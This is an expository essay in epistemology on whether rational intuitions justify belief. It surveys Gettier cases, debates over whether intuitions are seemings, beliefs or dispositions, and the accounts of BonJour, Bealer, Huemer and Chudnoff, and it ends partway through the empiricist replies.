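# Rational intuition as a source of justification: rationalists, empiricists and the problem of misleading intuitions

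## What a rational intuition is and what the two sides dispute

A rational intuition is a conscious state in which a proposition seems true on reflection alone, without perception, memory or deliberate inference. Two examples of such propositions are that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, and that if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. These seem true to most people who understand them, without their having to inspect any coloured objects or measure anybody. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether the fact that a proposition seems true in this way gives a person a reason to believe it. Rationalists hold that it does, while empiricists hold that our reasons come from experience or from the meanings of words.

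### The vocabulary of justification

Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. A driver whose fuel gauge reads half full has justification for believing that the tank is half full, even if the gauge is broken, as long as she has no way of telling. Her justification is prima facie, meaning that it stands unless something defeats it, such as a mechanic telling her that the needle sticks.

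Justification is a priori when it is independent of experience, apart from the experience needed to acquire the concepts. A person may have to see some colours before she can think about red and green, but after that she does not have to check surfaces to be justified in believing that nothing can be red and green all over at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts "All vixens are female", which thought alone can justify, with "All vixens are cunning", which requires some observation of foxes. "All vixens are female" is also analytic, meaning true in virtue of meaning. Replacing "vixen" with its synonym "female fox" turns the sentence into a truth of logic, that all female foxes are female. No swap of synonyms turns the claim about red and green into a truth of logic. Philosophers call such truths synthetic, and much of the dispute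 between rationalists and empiricists is about whether anyone can have a priori justification for believing them.

A kind of justification is fallible if a person can have it for a false belief. Kant may have had a priori justification for believing that every event has a cause, but many physicists now think that some subatomic events have none. Justification is defeasible if further information can remove it. Someone might find it obvious that happiness is good however it comes about, then lose the justification for believing it when they think of a man who gets his happiness from other people's suffering. A true belief can also lose its justification. A mathematician who has worked through a correct proof can lose her justification for believing the theorem when competent colleagues tell her that the proof probably contains a mistake.

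### An intuition at work: the Gettier case

The standard example of an intuition used against a theory concerns the old definition of knowledge, on which a person knows a proposition exactly when it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. Gettier (1963) attacked this definition in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* He assumed that justification is fallible and that it carries over in deduction: if Smith has justification for believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then he has justification for believing Q.

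Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is a justified true belief, but he does not seem to know it, because it is made true by the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

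Gettier's other case works the same way. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, picks a city at random, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But Jones is driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Almost all epistemologists came to agree that the traditional definition of knowledge had failed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*. Gettier persuaded them without reporting any observations. He described a situation, wrote that it was "clear" that Smith does not know, and relied on readers to find it clear too. Bealer's *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), the fullest modern defence of this practice, separates two intuitions in a reader's response to such a case, both of which the counterexample needs. One is that the situation could arise, and the other is that the person in it would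 lack knowledge.

### Belief, disposition or seeming

Philosophers disagree about what sort of state that reader is in. The most economical answer is that it is simply a belief, since this adds no new kind of mental state to the ones everybody already accepts. The metaphysician David Lewis wrote in 1983 that "our 'intuitions' are simply opinions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) takes this passage as the model of the account.

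The difficulty with the view that intuitions are beliefs is that things can seem true to people who do not believe them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outward on one line and inward on the other, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has measured the lines and believes they are equal. Bealer reports a similar experience with the naive comprehension axiom of set theory, on which every condition determines a set containing all and only the things that meet it. He knows the axiom leads to a contradiction and disbelieves it, but it still seems true to him. He also has beliefs that are not accompanied by any such seeming. For example, he believes that 25 squared is 625 only because he once calculated it or read it in a table. Some philosophers therefore count only beliefs formed without conscious inference as intuitions.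 This restriction still lets in ordinary perceptual beliefs, and it does not account for Bealer's intuition about the comprehension axiom, because he does not believe the axiom.

Peter van Inwagen suggested in 1997 that some intuitions are tendencies that draw us towards a proposition "without taking us all the way to acceptance". On this account, an intuition is a disposition to believe, so a person can have an intuition without the belief. But the account also covers dispositions that are not intuitions, such as a person's disposition to believe that there is a dog behind her if she turns round and looks. Ernest Sosa's 1998 version includes only dispositions that rest on understanding the proposition alone.

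Bealer holds that an intuition is a seeming, a state in which something appears to be so whether or not the person believes it, and that it is neither a belief nor a disposition. His example is a student meeting one of De Morgan's laws, for instance that denying "P or Q" amounts to denying P and denying Q. At first the law often seems neither true nor false to her. Then, after a moment's reflection, "it now just seems true". This change happens at a particular time, and Bealer thinks a disposition is not the sort of thing that happens in this way. While writing his paper, he was inclined to believe countless things about numbers but had no intuitions about them, because his mind was already occupied.

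Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, reply that intuitions need not be conscious events, since we can truly say that Gettier has a certain intuition while he is asleep. Inferring that intuitions are always conscious because they are conscious whenever we check is like inferring that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever we open the door. They are right about how people use the word "intuition". Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, accepts that usage but sets it aside, because the dispute is about the state that occurs when a proposition actually strikes somebody as true.

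Bengson also uses two cases to show that seemings and inclinations to believe can occur without each other. In the first, a philosopher is convinced that everything is physical. It still strikes her that there could be a zombie, a physical duplicate of a conscious person with no consciousness, but she trusts her theory so much that she no longer feels any inclination to believe that zombies are possible. In the second, a scientist has read decisive evidence against his theory about an extinct species of locust. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he is still inclined to believe it because he is attached to it.

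Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply to cases like the zombie by arguing that inclinations can conflict. A dieter can be inclined to eat the cake and more strongly inclined not to. Similarly, someone who rejects the comprehension axiom may still have a weaker inclination to believe it. In *What Intuitions Are Like*, Chudnoff (2011) argues that if this weaker inclination is unconscious, it cannot be the intuition, because the intuition is conscious. If it is conscious, he should be able to find it in himself, but he cannot.

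It is hard to settle the matter by introspection because other people introspect and report something different. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement* (2004) that so-called intuitions are just applications of our ordinary capacities for judgement. In 2007 he wrote that he was aware of "no intellectual seeming beyond my conscious inclination to believe the Gettier proposition". With naive comprehension, too, he found only an inclination to believe, which he resists because he knows better.

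Chudnoff responds that Williamson may be looking for the wrong thing, a separate item alongside his thoughts and mental images. When someone hears a melody, their impressions of the notes make up the experience by fitting together in the right way, without an additional auditory impression. Chudnoff thinks that thoughts and imaginings can make up an intuition in a similar way. He describes a man, Albert, who wonders whether every diameter of a circle is a line of symmetry. Albert pictures a circle and imagines folding it along various diameters, and at some point his thoughts and images fit together and the proposition appears true.

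This is a good account of how someone could have the experience and miss it. Chudnoff calls it a conjecture that Williamson would find the experience if he searched as Chudnoff advises. Albert is also not the ideal example, because Williamson had already allowed that intuition in geometry can have a rich, almost perceptual character. He found nothing of the kind in the Gettier case.

Hunt, in *Intuitions Might Not Be Sui Generis*, argues that resistance to contrary evidence does not neatly separate intuitions from beliefs. Some intuitions fade under argument, as when killing one person to save five no longer even seems wrong to a committed utilitarian, and some beliefs, such as prejudices, survive any amount of contrary evidence. Hunt thinks that a person who "intuits" what she rejects may just have two conflicting beliefs. That is possible, but it is a strange description of someone who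 has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and still sees them as unequal, and the comprehension axiom looks like a similar case. The argument from illusion gives good reason to think that some intuitions are not beliefs, but much less reason to think that every verdict philosophers call an intuition is a seeming of Bealer's kind. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, was still defending such states against Williamson's doubts.

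Each side's account of what an intuition is affects what it can argue later. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux class intuitions as inclinations and conclude that they play a persuasive role in philosophy, not an evidential one. Bealer and Bengson liken intuitions to perceptual experiences, so they can ask why perceptual seemings should count as evidence if intuitive ones do not.

### Hunches, expertise and falling houses

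In everyday speech, people call many things intuitions that rationalists do not mean to defend, such as hunches. Suppose a friend holds out two closed fists and asks which one has the coin. You may have a hunch that it is in the left, but it does not seem to you that the coin is there. The hunch disappears when your friend opens the right hand and shows you the coin, whereas a seeming is harder to dislodge.

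Psychologists also use the word "intuition" for experts' quick judgements. An experienced neonatal nurse can judge at once that an infant has sepsis, and a firefighter can judge where a fire will go next without weighing up the options. These judgements may be excellent, but they draw on long experience of infants and fires, and nobody could reach them by reflecting on the concepts of an infant or a fire.

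Physical intuitions are closer to rational intuitions. It seems obvious that a house will fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it, but it does not seem that the house *must* fall, because we can make sense of it staying put or even rising into the air. With "if P, then not not-P", there seems to be no alternative. Bealer takes this appearance of necessity as the mark of a rational intuition, though he admits that he is unsure how to analyse it. One problem is that a beginner may have the intuition without ever having thought about necessity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joel Pust addresses this by requiring only that the proposition would seem necessary to her if she considered whether it was.

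The same proposition can be intuitive to one person and not to another. Bengson retells the story of the mathematician Ramanujan, who noticed that his taxi was number 1729 and saw immediately that this is the smallest number that can be written as the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1 + 1728 and 729 + 1000). Bengson believes this too, but it has never struck him as true in that way.

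### Three positions

An older dispute between rationalists and empiricists concerned whether we are born with certain concepts or pieces of knowledge. Where the contents of the mind come from is a separate question from whether our beliefs are justified. Someone could acquire every concept she has through her senses and still have a priori justification for believing that nothing is red and green all over. Evolution might also have given all of us a belief that nobody has good reason to hold. John Locke, for example, spent the first book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* attacking innate knowledge, but he also held that the mind perceives "by bare Intuition" that white is not black.

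Three positions on justification matter here. Moderate rationalism is the view that rational intuitions give prima facie justification, though they can be wrong. It is moderate compared with the view of Descartes, who thought that what we know by intuition is beyond the slightest doubt. Moderate empiricism is the view that a priori justification exists, but only for analytic truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) attributes roughly this position to most of the classical empiricists, who accepted intuition as a guide only to the relations among our own concepts. Radical empiricism is the view that only experience or observation supplies evidence, even for a claim such as "all vixens are female".

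Moderate rationalists, moderate empiricists and radical empiricists can all agree that nothing is red and green all over and that Smith's true conclusion about the ten coins is not knowledge. They can also agree that these things are obvious at first glance. They disagree about what makes the beliefs reasonable. A moderate rationalist can cite the seeming itself. A moderate empiricist has to show that the proposition about colours is analytic, find support for it in experience, or give up the claim that it is justified. A radical empiricist has to explain how experience supports all of these beliefs, including the one about vixens.

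The moderate empiricist's distinction between analytic and synthetic propositions is also hard to draw by introspection. Bealer compares two propositions. One is that if one region of space is part of a second, and the second is part of a third, then the first is part of the third. The other is that if one organism is a descendant of a second, and the second is a descendant of a third, then the first is a descendant of the third. Philosophers have traditionally classed the proposition about regions as synthetic and the one about descendants as analytic, because the latter follows from a standard definition of "descendant". Bealer finds no relevant difference in how the two strike him. If he is right, a person cannot tell by introspection which of her intuitions a moderate empiricist would let her rely on, so she would first need a theory of analyticity.

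## How rationalists say an intuition justifies a belief

Even if an intuition is a seeming of Bealer's kind, a rationalist still has to explain why it is reasonable to believe what seems true. Philosophers' constant reliance on intuitions does not explain this. As Bealer notes in *A Theory of the A Priori* (1999), people can use astrology charts as evidence about the future, but that does not make the charts evidence. Some rationalists think the justification comes from what it is like to have an intuition, and others think it comes from a connection between intuitions and truth.

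### The intuiting and the intuited

Gettier's reader has two possible pieces of evidence. One is the psychological fact that it seems to her that Smith does not know, which philosophers call the intuiting. The other is the proposition that Smith does not know, which they call the intuited.

The proposition a reader intuits is a more natural candidate for her evidence than the fact that she intuits it. Gettier's argument is about Smith, coins and knowledge, and none of its premises mentions anybody's state of mind. If the reader's evidence consisted only of psychological facts, she would also have to explain how facts about her mind could support conclusions about knowledge or morality, and a sceptic would deny that they can. Bealer accordingly says that when philosophers use an intuition as evidence, they use its content.

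But the proposition alone cannot explain the justification. Suppose one reader finds it obvious that Smith does not know, while another has no idea and settles on the same answer by tossing a coin. Both now accept the same proposition, but only the first reader can reasonably use it against the old definition of knowledge, because only she has the intuition that it is true.

According to Joel Pust, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intuition, having the intuition gives the reader prima facie justification for believing that Smith does not know, without her having to infer it from anything else. She can then use that proposition as a premise and argue that, because Smith has a justified true belief but does not know, the old definition is wrong. Her argument does not include the premise "it seems to me that Smith does not know", although without the intuition she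 would have had no justification for the premise she does use. Similarly, someone who looks out of the window and sees rain reasons from the fact that it is raining, not from a premise about her visual experience.

Pust thinks it would be self-defeating to insist that all philosophical reasoning start from premises about what seems true. One difficulty is that a person reasoning this way also has to see that her premises support her conclusion. If she could appeal only to another premise, about how that support seems to her, she would have one more premise to connect to the conclusion.

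Climenhaga (2018), in *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy*, defends treating the fact that someone has an intuition as evidence, and allows that the content of the intuition may be evidence too. He starts from three habits of philosophers. First, they tend to believe what they find intuitive. Second, when an intuition conflicts with their theory, they try to explain why it is misleading. Functionalists, for instance, think that a mental state consists in how a system is organised. Most admit that the population of China would not seem to have experiences even if its members were organised like the parts of a brain, and they work hard to explain this intuition away. Third, philosophers reject a theory more confidently when it has several counterexamples of different kinds. Climenhaga argues that philosophers have these habits because they use their intuitions as evidence.

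His defence is probabilistic. A fact is evidence for a hypothesis if the fact is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks the old definition of knowledge is as likely to be right as wrong, and that her chance of having an intuition against it is 0.8 if it is wrong and 0.2 if it is right. If she has the intuition, she should raise her probability that the definition is wrong from 0.5 to 0.8. A second intuition, about a very different case, should raise it to about 0.94 if the two are independent. A second intuition about a nearly identical case would add much less, because anything that misled her about one case would probably mislead her about the other. It therefore makes sense to look for diverse counterexamples.

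The calculation is fine, but it needs those two starting probabilities, which amount to an opinion about how reliable her intuitions are. With suitable background information, any fact can be evidence for almost anything. A coin landing heads would be evidence that Smith lacks knowledge if she had reason to think that somebody had rigged it to land heads only when he lacks knowledge. Most rationalists want to defend the stronger claim that an intuition gives a person a reason even if she has no opinion about how reliable her intuitions are.

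### BonJour's apparent insights

Laurence BonJour (*In Defense of Pure Reason*, 1998) holds that when someone finds it obvious that nothing can be red and green all over, she has a rational insight. In his view, she grasps that the proposition must be true, without inferring it from anything.

By definition, nobody can have an insight into a falsehood, but BonJour wants to allow for mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore traces the justification to *apparent* insights, in which a proposition appears to be necessarily true whether or not it is.

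BonJour holds that an apparent insight justifies a belief directly. A person does not first have to show that her apparent insights are usually correct, just as she does not have to show that her eyesight is usually correct before she can reasonably believe that there is a tomato in front of her. If she had to check every source against another one first, she could never justify any belief.

The weakest point in this account is the link between the appearance and the reason. John Hawthorne supposes that apparent insights come with a special feeling, which he calls Glow. He asks whether a seeming would still be evidence if it had no Glow, if the person did not notice its Glow (supposing that is possible), or if she noticed the Glow but it was unreliable. If Glow matters only because it accompanies truths, then reliability seems to be what justifies the belief. If Glow accompanies falsehoods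 just as often, it is hard to see why it should matter. Hawthorne suspects that these questions have no good answers as long as philosophers assume that only what a person can access from the inside bears on her justification.

A defender of BonJour can reply that such a state always gives a person a prima facie reason, and that she loses her justification if she learns that her Glow is unreliable. This reply works well if she does learn this, but if she never does, the defender has only asserted that the feeling gives her a reason, which is what Hawthorne was asking BonJour's side to explain.

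BonJour made the problem harder in 2001, when he wrote in response to Boghossian that these appearances are more like perceptual sensations, and are not appearances *that* something is the case. If it seems to someone that nothing is red and green all over, it is clear which belief the seeming could support. But a sensation that does not represent anything as being the case could accompany any thought, so BonJour needs something else to tie it to one proposition.

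### Bealer's tie between intuition and truth

Bealer thinks that only a connection with truth could explain why intuitions are evidence. But he rejects, as a general theory, the simplest version of this connection, that a source provides evidence exactly when it is reliable, meaning that most of what it delivers is true. If people had always lied to someone in ways she could not detect, their testimony would still give her reasons for belief. And a reliable clairvoyant does not seem to have evidence just because her visions turn out to be true.

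Bealer's solution is to require reliability only of basic sources, whose authority does not come from any other source. For him, the basic sources are experience and intuition. A calculator is not basic, because a person trusts its readings because of other things she knows. Testimony is not basic either. It gives her evidence as long as the best theory she could build from her basic sources implies that it is reliable, which can happen even when everyone is lying to her.

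A basic source must be more than contingently reliable. Bealer imagines a creature that guesses whether extremely difficult mathematical propositions are true. Superior beings on a distant planet have proved these propositions, and they use telepathy to make the creature guess correctly whenever the question comes up. In this story, a law of nature guarantees that the guesses are right. The creature has never heard of these beings and could not prove any of the propositions itself. Bealer thinks that when it guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it plainly has no reason to believe the theorem. This would not change if correct guessing had contributed to the evolution of the creature's species, because the creature would still only be guessing.

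The example convincingly shows that someone can be completely reliable about mathematics without having any justification. It also bears on Hawthorne's questions to BonJour. If reliability were all that mattered about a seeming, the creature's guesses would be just as good.

Bealer concludes that a basic source must be necessarily tied to the truth, a view he calls modal reliabilism. A source is basic exactly when there are suitably good cognitive conditions in which anyone who built a theory from what the source delivers would necessarily end up with one that correctly sorts most of those deliverances into true and false. The creature's guesses fail this test, because a creature in excellent cognitive conditions but without telepathic helpers could guess wrong every time.

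The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the requirement as saying that the deliverances of a basic source would be mostly true in ideal conditions. Bealer's own wording gives a larger role to the theory, which can identify an intuition as false. Someone building a theory of sets, for example, would reject the naive comprehension axiom, however true it seemed. Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, says that a single intuition can be mistaken, and so can one person's best attempt to systematise her intuitions. Coming close to the conditions he has in mind may take many people working together over generations, and he thinks it is an open question whether human beings will ever come close enough. For elementary propositions, however, he thinks we already approximate those conditions.

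### Concept possession as a guarantee

A necessary tie of this kind could exist only if something explained it. Bealer finds the explanation in what it takes to understand a concept. A person can use a concept while misunderstanding it, like someone who thinks she has arthritis in her thigh, or while understanding it only partly, like someone who does not know whether a contract has to be in writing. A person who fully possesses a concept neither misunderstands it nor understands it only partly.

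Bealer illustrates full possession with a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon", in her diary. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and figures with a thousand sides, but by chance has never considered whether a triangle could be a multigon. Suppose that her word expresses a definite concept, which she fully possesses, and that a multigon is either any closed, straight-sided plane figure or only one with at least five sides. One day she considers triangles, with a clear head and no distractions. It will seem to her that a triangle can be a multigon if any such figure counts, and that it cannot if multigons need at least five sides. If she had the wrong intuition, Bealer would conclude that she did not fully possess the concept or that something was wrong with her cognitive conditions.

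To generalise this, Bealer considers propositions that identify one property with another, such as that being a multigon is being a closed, straight-sided plane figure. A person settles that such a proposition is true "with a priori stability" if her systematised intuitions support it and would go on supporting it however much her mind improved and however many new concepts she learned, as long as she kept understanding the proposition in the same way. Full understanding is then, to a first approximation, the way of understanding for which this holds of necessity:

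The proposition is true if and only if it is possible to settle with a priori stability that it is true.

The "if" makes intuitions a guide to the truth in the long run, and the "only if" ensures that there are enough of them to settle the question. Bealer later weakens the "only if" to allow for truths that nobody could discover by reflection, such as that water is H2O.

This explanation is ingenious and involves no mysterious faculty, but it moves the difficulty to the question of whether a person fully possesses a concept. If full possession guarantees good intuitions by definition, a person who wonders whether to trust her intuition about knowledge has to wonder whether she fully possesses that concept, and Bealer's definition gives her no separate way to find out. The woman with the diary has the right intuition because Bealer stipulated that she fully possesses her concept, which nobody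 can do in her own case.

### The deceived thinker

The most famous objection to reliability as a requirement for justification is Stewart Cohen's "new evil demon" case from 1984. In it, people have exactly the same experiences and beliefs as we do, but a demon deceives them about everything around them, so their perceptions are completely unreliable. Yet they seem just as reasonable as we are in believing what they do, since nothing available to them distinguishes their situation from ours. Many philosophers conclude that an unreliable source can justify a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even those who accept this conclusion usually think that good evidence of the source's unreliability would defeat the justification.

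Bealer can accept that the demon's victims have evidence. Suppose the demon also interferes with their reasoning, so that most of what seems obvious to them is false. Intuition can still be a basic source for them, because the definition concerns what people would achieve in good cognitive conditions, and the demon has not changed that by making the victims' actual conditions bad.

This gets the right result, but in a strange way. A victim has a reason to believe what seems true to her because somebody in much better conditions, which she will never reach, could build an accurate theory from such seemings. It is hard to see how that affects how reasonable she is now. The same problem arises, less dramatically, for anyone thinking about a hard question in philosophy, since human beings, as Bealer admits, may never come close enough to the right conditions.

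### Whether understanding is enough

Some rationalists doubt that understanding can support all the intuitions that justify beliefs. *Is Intuition Based On Understanding?* (Chudnoff, 2012) uses the example of the Jordan curve theorem, which states that any closed curve in a plane that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Most people find this obvious after a moment's thought, and they seem justified in believing it.

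One possible explanation is that they picture a wobbly loop, notice that it has an inside and an outside, and generalise. This would be unreliable, because picturing a few curves also suggests that a continuous curve must have a tangent at most of its points, with smooth stretches between any sharp corners. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians discovered continuous curves that have no tangent anywhere, which nobody can picture. Another possible explanation is that people unconsciously deduce the theorem from exact definitions of its terms. But when the mathematician Thomas Hales formalised a proof, it took around 20 million elementary steps, and nobody could plausibly run through those in a moment. Chudnoff does not think that savants, who can do some calculations as fast as a machine, show that this is possible. There is evidence that they represent problems in unusual ways that make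 them easier, and they may not be drawing only on their concepts.

His other example is a student of set theory who has learned the standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms and then considers the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. This seems true to her, but it does not follow from the axioms that sum up her understanding of sets. Later she may learn that the axiom implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled as two balls of the same size. That might defeat her justification, but Chudnoff thinks she had some before then.

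These examples are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that understanding a concept means possessing information from which intuitions follow. They are less of a problem for Bealer, who can say that fully possessing the concept of a set includes being able to have the right intuitions about sets, whether or not they follow from a definition. He would still have to explain how the student came to have a correct intuition about the axiom of choice.

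In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian describes his long effort to show that people can have justification for believing some propositions merely because they understand them. He still thinks so, but he no longer thinks that understanding explains every case. One example is the moral proposition that it is always wrong to torture children for fun. Suppose that "wrong" means something like "deserving disapproval or punishment". If the proposition seemed true merely because people understood the word "wrong", they could not sensibly ask whether torturing children for fun deserves disapproval, just as they could not sensibly ask whether a vixen is female. Boghossian thinks that the question about torture always makes sense, even if the answer is obvious. He infers that people's justification for believing the proposition comes from an intuition that does not depend on their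 understanding of it, and he seems to think the same of synthetic propositions in general.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that people can understand "wrong" shallowly or deeply. Someone with a shallow understanding knows that wrong acts deserve disapproval, and someone with a deep one also grasps that certain acts, such as torturing children for fun, are clear examples of wrongness. Similarly, a person may know only that opium can cause sleep, while a chemist understands how it acts on the brain.

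But professional moral philosophers, who presumably understand "wrong" as deeply as anybody, sometimes have conflicting intuitions about what is wrong. Boghossian explains such conflicts by saying that the theories philosophers hold can affect their intuitions. A defender of deep understanding can use that explanation too, so the conflicts do not settle the matter. A more serious worry is that "deep understanding of wrongness" may just mean knowing which acts are wrong, in which case it could not explain how anybody knows this. Against Boghossian, Williamson denies both that understanding ever justifies a belief in the ways Boghossian describes and that intellectual seemings are needed to fill the gap.

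### Huemer's principle

Michael Huemer has a much simpler account, which he calls phenomenal conservatism. He holds that when a proposition seems true to someone, she thereby has "at least prima facie justification" for believing it (*Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, 2001, quoted in Chudnoff, *The nature of intuitive justification*, 2010). This account does not require reliability, full understanding or an appearance of necessity.

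"Thereby" means that the seeming is enough by itself. The person does not need a belief about where the seeming came from or an argument that her seemings are usually accurate. The justification is only prima facie, so she can lose it by learning that the proposition is false or that her seeming is untrustworthy. The principle covers seemings of every kind, such as a bicycle's looking red and its seeming that nothing can be red and green all over. According to Huemer, both seemings give a person a reason to believe what seems so, and no special theory of rational intuition is necessary.

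The principle easily accounts for the demon's victims, who have the same seemings as we do and therefore the same prima facie justification. It also gives a plausible result for Bealer's creature as he describes it. The creature guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but the theorem does not seem true to it, so the principle gives it no justification. If the superior beings made the theorem seem true instead of just prompting a guess, the principle would give the creature some justification. Many people will find that harder to accept, since the creature would still know nothing about why the theorem holds.

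Peter Markie turned this sort of unease into an objection in 2005. Two people are panning for gold, and a nugget appears in the pan. One, an expert, has learned to recognise gold by sight. The other lacks this skill but wants so badly to find gold that the nugget seems to him to be gold. If seemings always give prima facie justification, both prospectors have it, but Markie thinks only the expert does.

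Chudnoff points out that the story can be read in two ways. Perhaps the wishful prospector sees the pebble neutrally, as a yellowish lump, and his desire makes him interpret it as gold. Then the pebble does not look like gold to him, so a principle about how things perceptually look does not imply that he has any justification. This does not obviously help Huemer, whose principle is about seemings in general. Alternatively, his desire may change his visual experience, so that the pebble does look like gold to him. In that case, a defender of the principle could accept that he has prima facie justification, which he would lose if he learned that his desire had affected his experience. Or the defender could follow the philosopher James Pryor and restrict the principle to certain basic features that experience represents, which may not include being gold.

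The same difficulty affects intuitions. Imagine a man who grew up among people who despised another caste. It seems obvious to him on reflection, without any argument, that members of that caste deserve less than he does. If he knows that his upbringing caused this intuition, he has a defeater. But if he has never had any reason to think about its origin, Huemer's principle implies that he has some justification for believing that they deserve less.

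Accepting this is consistent, and it has the advantage of treating people alike when everything seems the same to them. But it makes prima facie justification very easy to get. We might excuse the wishful prospector for his belief because he has no idea that his desire is misleading him, but his ignorance is not obviously a reason to think that there is gold in the pan.

### Chudnoff and the awareness of what makes a proposition true

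Chudnoff agrees with Huemer that seemings can justify beliefs by themselves, but he thinks the experience must involve more than a proposition's seeming true. It must also have what he calls "presentational phenomenology". An experience has this feature with respect to a proposition when the proposition seems true to you and you also seem to be aware of something that makes it true. Suppose you see your friend smile, and it looks to you as if she is smiling and as if she is happy. You seem to see the smile itself, which makes it true that she is smiling, but you seem to see only a sign of her happiness. Your experience therefore has presentational phenomenology with respect to her smiling, but not with respect to her being happy.

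He thinks that intuitions can have the same feature. One of his examples is the proposition that the larger of two numbers is the average of their sum and their difference:

max(m, n) = ((m + n) + |m − n|) / 2

Here |m − n| is the gap between the two numbers. With 7 and 3, the sum is 10 and the gap is 4, which makes 14, and half of 14 is 7. Checking a few examples like this might persuade somebody that the formula is correct without her seeing why. Chudnoff's character Albert thinks about what the formula does. The gap is the amount by which the smaller number falls short of the larger, so adding it to the sum of the two numbers gives twice the larger number. Halving that gives the larger number. Now the formula seems true to him, and he also seems to be aware of the operation that makes it true.

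An obvious objection is that Albert has proved the formula in his head, so his justification comes from an inference. Chudnoff replies that a person can reflect on a proposition in two ways. She can find other propositions that support it, in which case she believes it because of an argument, or she can get a clearer view of the thing it is about. He thinks Albert's reflections do the second, and that anyone who follows them will feel the difference. This is persuasive for the formula, because the steps do make it easier to see what the operation is. But Albert's thoughts would also serve as the steps of a short proof, and it is hard to tell whether he is using them as premises or only to attend to the operation.

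The account has an advantage in the dispute about whether intuitions are seemings, beliefs or inclinations to believe. Even if Albert is only consciously inclined to believe the formula, Chudnoff can say that this inclination comes with an apparent awareness of what makes the formula true. The account also provides a reason for Pryor's restriction. A nugget is gold because of its hidden structure, and nobody has an apparent awareness of that structure from looking into a pan. If the principle is restricted in this way, neither the wishful prospector nor the expert gets justification from his experience alone. The expert relies on what he has learned about how gold looks. Chudnoff leaves open whether to accept the restriction.

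If Chudnoff does accept it, he can exclude many badly caused seemings, but not all. A wish or a demon that can make a proposition seem true to someone can presumably also make it seem to her that she is aware of what makes it true. Chudnoff would then have to say, as Huemer does, that she has prima facie justification.

The restriction could also exclude too much. It seems true without any reflection that 2 is greater than 1, and Chudnoff raises the worry that an experience this minimal may not include a sense of being aware of anything that makes the proposition true. The Gettier case is difficult in a different way. Chudnoff argues that philosophical intuitions can have presentational phenomenology too, but while we can at least name the operation in the mathematical case, it is much less clear what a reader would seem to be aware of when it seems to her that Smith does not know.

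In comments on Chudnoff's book *Intuition* (2013), Manning says that Chudnoff's account depends entirely on whether intuitions present people with abstract things that make propositions true. Witmer finds nothing occult in the link Chudnoff describes between intuitions and abstract objects, but he questions whether it amounts to an awareness that could give anyone knowledge. Chudnoff replies to both in *Intuition, Presentational Phenomenology, and Awareness of Abstract Objects*, where he describes his view as a traditional Platonic one, on which intuition is a form of intellectual perception.

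Many philosophers have found the idea of perceiving abstract objects mysterious, which is one reason accounts that rely only on understanding are popular. Moffett (2025), in *The Indispensability of Intuitions*, argues that intuitions are a familiar part of mental life and no more puzzling as evidence than anything else we rely on. He treats them as a distinct kind of mental state and holds that giving them up would undermine knowledge well beyond mathematics and philosophy. If he is right, it is unfair to hold intuition to a higher standard than perception. That would not help rationalists choose between Huemer and Chudnoff, though, because Markie's prospector example raises the same problem for perception.

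Witmer's doubt also damages Chudnoff's account of justification less than his account of knowledge. To have justification for believing the formula about the larger of two numbers, Albert only has to *seem* to be aware of the operation that makes it true. He could have that experience even if no one is ever aware of an abstract object.

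## How critics account for the same knowledge without rational intuition

Most critics of rational intuition agree that people know some logic, some arithmetic and a few simple facts about colour, so they need to explain how people know these things without it. Three good test cases for their explanations are modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q"), the sum 7 + 5 = 12, and the fact that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time.

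### Truth in virtue of meaning

According to moderate empiricists, understanding an analytic truth is enough to justify believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a possible explanation, using the concept of a bachelor. Someone willing to apply this concept to men she believes to be married does not have it. Having the concept therefore makes a person reliable about whether bachelors are unmarried, and she needs no further insight into bachelors.

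Williamson doubts that a person must accept even "every vixen is a vixen" in order to understand it. He describes a competent English speaker, Peter, who thinks the sentence is true only if there is at least one vixen, and who also believes that there are no foxes. Peter therefore rejects the sentence, but it would be odd to say that he does not know what "every" means. A moderate empiricist can answer that Peter's understanding entitles him to believe the sentence, whether or not he does. She then has to explain where the entitlement comes from, since it cannot come from a disposition shared by everyone who understands the words.

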